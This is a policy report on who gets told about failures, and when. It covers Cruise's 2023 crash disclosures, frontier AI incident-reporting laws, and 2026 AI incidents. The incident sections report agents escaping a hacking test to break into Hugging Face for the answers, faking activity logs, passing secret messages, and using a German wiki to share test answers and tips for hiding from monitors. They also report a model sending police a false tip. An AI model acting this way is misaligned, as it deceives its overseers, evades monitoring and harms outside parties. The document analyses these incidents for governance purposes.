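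Neither the clip nor the first messages to regulators included the dragging, which hardly anyone at Cruise knew about at the time. At 3:45 a.m., engineering director Matt Wood posted in a company chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it. Cruise held all the briefings below after that meeting. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and the DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars.

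| Audience | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them an account or video that included the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, all day | The car stopped immediately after hitting her | 24 October, in a blog post |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A summary without the dragging; the video failed before that point | 1:40 p.m. the same day, by sending the full video |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | A summary without the dragging; the two sides dispute how much video the officials saw | 13 October at the latest, by uploading the video |
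| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A summary without the dragging, by phone | 19 October, by sending the video in reply to a formal request |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, which played properly | During the briefing, when officials asked about the second movement |

Cruise's written reports were worse than its briefings. The first, which reached NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, left out the dragging. In the second, on 10 October, Cruise said there were no updates. Only the third, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. Cruise's top lawyer insisted on including this after pressure from GM.

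Cruise and the CPUC also disagree about the phone call. Cruise's representative said he had offered to show the video, and internal messages from later that month support him. The CPUC official who requested the video in writing swore that nobody at Cruise had offered it to her.

The self-reporting model predicts that Cruise would have told everyone about the dragging, because the chance of keeping it secret was close to zero. There was a trail of blood on the road, firefighters had freed the woman, and the car had recorded everything. The simplest explanation for why Cruise did not tell everyone is that nobody there weighed disclosure against secrecy for the company as a whole. The paralegal who wrote the first two reports did not know about the dragging when he filed the first. For the second, he asked colleagues whether there was any news and misunderstood the answer.

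On the morning of 3 October, managers deliberately left the company's public statement to the press unchanged, partly because they thought that editing it would damage their credibility. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

Staff planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. At a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the dragging the biggest issue, but staff did not raise it when the video failed. Two employees told investigators that a colleague had sounded relieved after the DMV briefing because the officials had not asked about the dragging.

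Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. However, the firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a different outcome in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise signed an agreement accepting responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A company may sign such an agreement to avoid a trial, but this one still carries more weight than the findings of a law firm Cruise hired.

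| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Attorney's Office | $500,000 criminal fine |
| CPUC | $112,500 |
| DMV | Suspended driverless permit |

*GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that NHTSA penalized Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise also found four earlier reports that needed more detail, so the problem went beyond this one crash.

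California's CPUC calculated Cruise's fine at $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information, and questioned its first offer of $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid the full $112,500. A daily fine gives a company a reason to correct a bad report quickly, but at this rate the total would take 134 days to exceed $1 million.

The suspended permit hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The company also lost its leaders and about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it, so nobody can say how much harm the omission alone caused.

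Cruise told regulators about the crash within a few hours, but its staff kept using a summary they had written before they knew the car had dragged a pedestrian. That outdated summary was a bigger problem than the order or speed of the company's messages. A notification plan should therefore name someone to keep a list of everyone the company has told and send them all a correction when the facts change.

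The omission failed partly because Cruise had briefed people who talked to others. City officials watched the full video on 3 October. The president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors then told *Forbes* that the car had dragged the woman, and the magazine reported it on 6 October. The DMV said it had heard about the dragging from another agency. When several outsiders receive the same evidence, a company finds it harder to tell some of them less than others.

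### The crash-reporting order

Cruise had to send its written reports to NHTSA under a Standing General Order on automated-driving crashes that the agency first issued in June 2021. In 2023, a company had to report a driverless car's crash if it caused injury or property damage and the automated system had been in use within the 30 seconds before it. The company did not have to decide whether its software was to blame. AI laws could use similar triggers, such as harm that occurs while an agent has control of an account.

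Cruise had to file a first report within one day, then updates after 10 and 30 days. The order required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but some employees believed they had to describe only the collision. Separate questions, such as "What did the vehicle do after the first impact?", would have made that reading less plausible.

In April 2025 the US Transportation Department announced a looser version of the order, which took effect that June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The order no longer covers driverless crashes that cause only minor property damage, below a $1,000 threshold. For cars with driver assistance, a crash no longer has to be reported just because the vehicle was towed. The department wanted to cut reporting that it considered unnecessary.

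Under the five-day limit, Cruise's first report would have been due on about 7 October, the day after *Forbes* published its story. The paralegal still left out the dragging a week after the crash, so a short deadline does not explain the omission, though the extra time might have let him find out what the engineers knew. But the longer limit gives NHTSA less chance to examine a damaged car before anyone repairs it. A phone call on the first day and a written account on the fifth would avoid both problems, as when airlines phone the NTSB and write later.

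### How outside notice affects repair

The patch-speed study suggests that publicity speeds up software repairs. For other products, the evidence here comes from single cases, which are harder to interpret because nobody knows how long the repair would otherwise have taken.

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should stop its cars until a quick fix was ready. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that one rare accident did not justify stopping them. The cars kept running without drivers in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the DMV suspended the permit. On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the crash.

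The suspension stopped the cars in California and probably made the repair more urgent, although the engineers may already have been working on one. If the DMV had known earlier, it could have acted sooner. But NHTSA had the full video by the afternoon of 3 October and did not tell Cruise until 12 October that it planned to open an investigation. Giving a regulator the facts shortens the period of danger only if its staff can examine them and act quickly.

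Some repairs take a long time no matter who knows about the fault, as with the 737 MAX. In such cases, early notice helps mainly by letting people stop using the product until it is fixed. A company can also repair a fault promptly while hiding the harm the fault caused, as Uber did.

Notifying people takes time from those making the repair. Wood, who had worked out from technical data that the car had moved, presented the video at four separate briefings on 3 October. Other engineers finished their analysis by about noon, so the briefings may not have delayed it. In a smaller company, the same person might have had to do both the briefings and the analysis.

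Suppose an AI developer has six engineers who can each work 12 hours on the first day of an incident. Five outside bodies each ask for an hour-long call with two engineers, who each need another hour to prepare. The calls and preparation take 20 of the team's 72 hours, or 28%. One shared call would take four hours, or about 6%. The developer could reduce the burden further by instead sending a liaison who attends the engineers' meetings but doesn't work on the fix.

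Engineers are worth interrupting only for people who can stop the harm or supply missing evidence, such as a cloud company that may hold the only complete logs. After the crash, Cruise also contacted congressional staff, lobbyists and trade representatives, who could not have made its cars safer that day.

### What regulators learn

A regulator that receives more reports can learn about fewer serious failures. Suppose its staff can read 400 reports a month. If a narrow rule produces 50 reports a month, five of them serious, the staff will read all five. If a broader rule produces 2,000, eight of them serious, and the staff read 400 at random, they will see only one or two of the serious ones on average.

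Software that sorts reports by severity could reverse that result if the reports are detailed enough to sort. Cruise's first report to NHTSA would probably have ranked high because it described an injured pedestrian. But it left out the car's second movement, the fact that mattered most for other Cruise cars. The follow-up reports should supply such details, and someone who has spoken to the investigating engineers should sign them.

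*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine industries and finds that learning from failures conflicts with punishing them. The same conflict led the FAA to hand near-miss reports to NASA. Few systems manage both tasks, so Wei and Heim suggest separate ones, such as a voluntary channel for learning and another where citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

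They also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that US aviation reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. These staff had no aircraft to repair and no insurance claim to protect, and they could see things a pilot might miss.

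NHTSA's investigation of Cruise also drew on information from outside the company. Of the four pedestrian incidents it covered, the manufacturer had reported two, and the agency knew of the other two only from social media posts. This is only one example, but it fits the record of medical devices.

People other than regulators can also use the information. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied the effects of laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft before and after each law while other states still had none. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.

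*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, estimated a reduction of just under 2%.

The effect could come from customers who closed accounts or checked their bank statements, or from companies that improved security to avoid sending embarrassing letters. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. A person who receives a breach letter may be more likely to notice a theft and complain, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

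Even so, this is some of the best evidence that telling affected parties reduces harm, though the reduction is modest. A letter helps only if the recipient reads it, understands the risk and can do something useful about it. A notice about an AI failure should therefore specify what to do, such as which passwords to change or which decisions to have a person recheck.

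## Who must be told of a frontier AI failure under current law

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some failures to a public authority. The EU's rules for the most powerful models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws start on 1 January 2027. The laws cover different events, so a developer may have to report the theft of a model within five days under the EU's rules but not have to report it under California's law.

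### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or emergency patients. The provider must report a serious incident, meaning one that leads directly or indirectly to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
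- serious harm to property or the environment

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider must report within 2 days if the incident affects infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days in other cases. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could spoil later analysis until it has told the authority, a rule that also applies to medical devices.

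The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. It must also protect any trade secrets in the information it receives. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking Article 73.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act is the only provision in these laws that puts recipients in order. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. For example, if a patient dies after a hospital's triage software sends them home, the hospital must tell the developer and then notify the authority itself. The developer hears slightly earlier than the authority but can't control whether the authority is told, unlike a US device maker, which is usually the only one to hear of an injury.

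Deployers do not have to follow this order yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws.

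Article 26(5) is among the postponed rules. The status of Article 73 is less clear, because an online text of the EU AI Act still lists its start date as 2 August 2026. But its duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have moved to the later dates. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) for consultation in September 2025, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Providers have only the draft to help them judge whether property damage counts as serious. Its criteria include the property's significance and whether the damage is permanent.

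### The largest general-purpose models in the EU

Frontier developers already have duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In practice, these are models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

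Article 55 gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, for developers that sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, list the deadlines:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
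| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns the developer found in monitoring, and the corrective measures. The developer must also keep the records for at least five years and tell deployers and users how they can report incidents to it.

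If a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen its model's weights, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. If it files on that date, its updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the matter on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July, more than four months after the first report.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it meets Article 55, and none of these dates bind it.

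Misbehaviour that harms nobody is hard to fit into the Code's categories. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, nobody had shown any measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applied. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay.

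The Act may also not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to an internal research model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI also named a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so whether the intrusion was reportable may depend on whether any model involved was on the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

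The AI Office can request information from providers without waiting for a report. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission probably asked for the number of incidents because the reports had not provided it.

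The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providing incomplete information or none at all. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

### California

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, works as follows.

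1. The developer discovers a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models.
2. It has 15 days to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
3. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model.
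4. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report. It doesn't have to.
5. The Office reviews the report. The Office or the attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

California law is weak on follow-up. A developer there can file one paragraph 15 days after discovering an incident and report nothing further, while the Code of Practice requires updates and a final report that gives the cause.

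Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

California's penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. If a hidden failure had a 20% chance of being detected, the expected fine for the developer with a €10 billion turnover would be €60 million at the EU's maximum and $200,000 at California's.

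The law requires reports only for models above the computing threshold and encourages them for other models. Developers keep getting more capability out of less computing, so some very capable models could eventually fall below the threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An earlier version defined such incidents as those causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the final text adopts California's definition. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as quite similar, though New York's requires more detailed safety frameworks. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the Act covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

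Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. It is also the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The reporting duties can't guarantee that a failure comes to light if the developer decides not to report it, but an auditor who reads the incident files could find it. California and New York already differ on timing, so a developer should check the Illinois statute for its deadline rather than assume it matches either state's.

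### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three state laws depend on this one definition, which has four alternatives.

| Alternative | What has to happen | An event it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | A theft that has hurt nobody so far |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | A cyberattack that costs $900 million and injures nobody |
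| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury | An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's servers |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | A model that ignores its controls openly |

A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

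California's law requires developers to report a near miss only if it involves deception by the model. If thieves copy a frontier model but have not yet used it, the developer does not have to tell the state, even though a warning would be most useful in the weeks after the theft.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Nobody died or was hurt, so only the definition's deception provision could apply. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

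They doubted that anyone could show deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may just have used every means available. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence has weakened this doubt. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an independent investigation by the evaluator METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear attempt to deceive whoever reads it, and it also undermines monitoring.

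Arnold and Llerena saw the exclusion for tests as a smaller obstacle. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and a model cheating on a hacking test does not mean the test was designed to elicit deception.

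The hardest requirement to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking skill raises the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI. The intrusion did limited financial harm and came nowhere near causing dozens of casualties.

The small loss at Hugging Face does not settle whether the deception clause applies, because the clause concerns what an event reveals about risk. Kodama and Chen list autonomous cyberattacks and the evasion of developers' control among the risks that SB 53 tells large developers to manage, and the intrusion involved both. Anyone arguing that the clause applies would still have to explain how the event made a loss of 50 lives or $1 billion more likely, and competent lawyers could easily disagree about that.

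The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so the evidence about the logs was not yet public. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the intrusion under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

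On the evidence now public, the intrusion probably meets every part of the deception clause except the one about catastrophic risk, which it may or may not meet. This uncertainty matters more than the result in this case, because before reporting, a developer has to decide what its model was trying to conceal and what that implies about future disasters. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce such information, so the law should not require it beforehand. The rule is also awkward for a developer that wants to report when in doubt, because it has to state why the incident qualifies.

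At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the definition is so narrow, a lack of reports could mean either that developers had nothing to report or that they were not reporting.

### One date, four failures

To see how the laws differ, suppose a large developer has signed the Code, has its model on sale in the EU, and discovers each of these events at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

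| Event | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 6 March | No duty | No duty |
| The developer loses control of an agent, which causes one death | 11 March | 16 March, or 09:00 on 2 March if others are in imminent danger | 09:00 on 4 March |
| An agent seriously disrupts a power grid, with no injuries and $200 million in damage | 3 March | No duty, unless the agent also deceived the developer | No duty, with the same exception |
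| A model fakes its logs to avoid its monitors and does no other harm | No clear duty | 16 March, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 09:00 on 4 March, on the same condition |

A developer must report the theft and the grid failure to the EU. State law is more likely than EU law to cover the faked logs, but neither clearly requires a report. A developer that reports only what the law clearly requires could therefore tell no one about the faked logs, even though they are the event that most directly concerns model misbehaviour.

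### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and bills such as the FRONTIER Act remain proposals. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that, after the intrusion, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described Congress as deadlocked and the Trump administration as trying to stop states from acting alone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thought a national law might be possible in early 2027, once a new Congress arrives. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly on concerns about AI.

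Federal rules could change who hears first about an AI failure in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead. Those rules need not require any report to the state, so California could end up relying on the federal government to share the reports it receives.

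### China

China spreads its reporting duties across more general rules. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than any Western deadline for AI. However, China's reporting duties depend on illegal content or a network incident, so they might not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing either.

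*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Who has no right to hear first

None of the AI laws described here requires a developer to tell affected parties before it tells an authority, and the state definition does not mention them as recipients. OpenAI could have complied fully with SB 53 without telling Hugging Face that its own agents were responsible. Article 20 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the field safety notice for medical devices. It requires the provider of a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act to correct or withdraw it and inform deployers. Deployers need not then tell the people the system judged or treated, and the Omnibus also postponed the Article 20 duty.

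Other laws require companies to notify some of these people. Under EU data protection law, for instance, a company must tell individuals when a leak of their data puts them at high risk. This rule does not cover a job applicant whom a faulty model wrongly rejected, because none of the applicant's data leaked.

Other developers have no right to a warning either. California's law lists the government bodies that may receive a report, and companies are not on the list. The EU can share confidential information with foreign authorities that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but a rival developer might hear only through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary scheme. Regulators on two continents could therefore know about a weakness while another company keeps running a model that shares it.

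The public is the last to be told. KQED notes that no law requires developers to disclose these failures publicly, though California requires companies that lose personal data to do so. California's annual summaries will omit names, and in a year with only one or two incidents, the Office may have to leave out most of the detail to preserve anonymity. The public can send reports to the Office, but the Office is only required to review those from developers.

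The table gives the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | First recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 or August 2028 | A deployer identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system | The provider, then the authorities | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, probably with little effect before December 2027 | A provider finds that its high-risk system likely caused a serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | Set by each country |
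| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice, in force | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that has systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53, in force | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
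| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

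## Who was told, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Developers had few firm reporting deadlines in 2026, so the dates in this section mostly reflect how quickly they understood an event and what they chose to do next. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with messages to one another. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. All three events arose in the companies' own training, testing or internal use, rather than in a product the public was using, but they all affected outsiders.

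### Hugging Face

Most of the dates for this break-in, which began in a hacking test, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | That team | 0 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to a message board, and they let the test continue | On-call staff | 32 |
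| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has taken control of an internal software server | Security responders and their leaders | 40 |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software | JFrog, which makes the software | 41 |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week | 46 to 48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public | 51 |
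| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Neither company sees the connection | 52 |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | 54 |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public | 56 |

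Hugging Face, the victim, issued the first public warning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, and said the company did not know which AI model had driven the attack. The warning was useful without that information, and users got it five days before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI told people quickly once it understood what had happened. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later. But the first sign had appeared in May, 55 days before OpenAI recognised the event.

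That count is harsh on the team that saw the first sign, because nobody could have recognised a break-in that was still six weeks away. In May, staff could have recognised only that agents were communicating and going online in ways the company had meant to prevent. If we count from the start of the intrusion on 11 July, it took eight days to get to the alert, one day to make the connection and one day to tell the public. On either count, telling people took a small share of the total time.

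In early July, much depended on what staff thought they were looking at. On 5 July they found a compromised server and a flaw in JFrog's software, and the next day they reported the flaw to JFrog through the usual procedure. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had found one eight days earlier. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again.

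OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also tested its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, on records of the incident and found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result probably overstates how well they would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

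Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI to the unauthorised coordination either, and that investigators found only a handful that considered doing so. OpenAI says some agents refused to take part, but they posted their refusals on a message board that staff were not reading, so no one at the company was alerted.

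### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited two people who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its notice. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

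Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. But the alert concerned OpenAI's systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

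Reuters also reported that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, while OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July. The earlier message was a customer's question about its own data, so it probably did not count as a discussion of who was responsible. By then both companies were investigating the same event, or soon would be, and neither knew that the other had the evidence it was missing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

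The start date depends on what is counted as part of the incident. Hugging Face's later reconstruction runs from 9 July at 02:28 UTC to 13 July at 14:14, but puts the time inside its own systems at about two and a half days. The longer period appears to include preparation on other companies' services. If the count starts on 9 July, OpenAI took ten days, rather than eight, to get an alert.

### The other recipients

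On 28 July, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident. It did not name the services, but said it would notify their owners directly. The public learned from Reuters, and from the company itself, that one case involved the cloud company Modal (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face then had to correct its report to clarify that the agents had entered a Modal customer's application and had not breached Modal.

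OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report and 36 days after the company's first announcement. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. The review therefore left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

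The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI for access and want to stay on good terms with it. That worry is reasonable, but the investigators still published embarrassing findings, including the faked activity logs. The investigation's narrow scope probably kept more from outsiders than any reluctance to criticise did, because it excluded the weeks in which OpenAI had missed the warning signs.

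### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, and hardly anyone had edited it for a decade. OpenAI's agents used it to pass one another answers to timed research tasks and tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits, many under names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

The dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

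| Date | What happened | Who knew | Days since first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first edit to the site | No person, as far as anyone has shown | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the edits and starts deleting them | The moderator | 9 |
| 16 June | Agents begin a surge of about 13,000 edits in a week | The moderator | 23 |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browse the site | Probably some OpenAI staff | 28 |
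| 22 June | The editing stops, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July | Probably some OpenAI staff | 29 |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits | The researchers, then Reuters | About 90 to 100 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | The public | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident | The public | 104 |

Researchers from a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed the incident. They had started searching the internet for traces of AI agents because of the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosing one incident can therefore expose others, which gives a company a reason to stay quiet even though everyone else has a reason to want disclosure.

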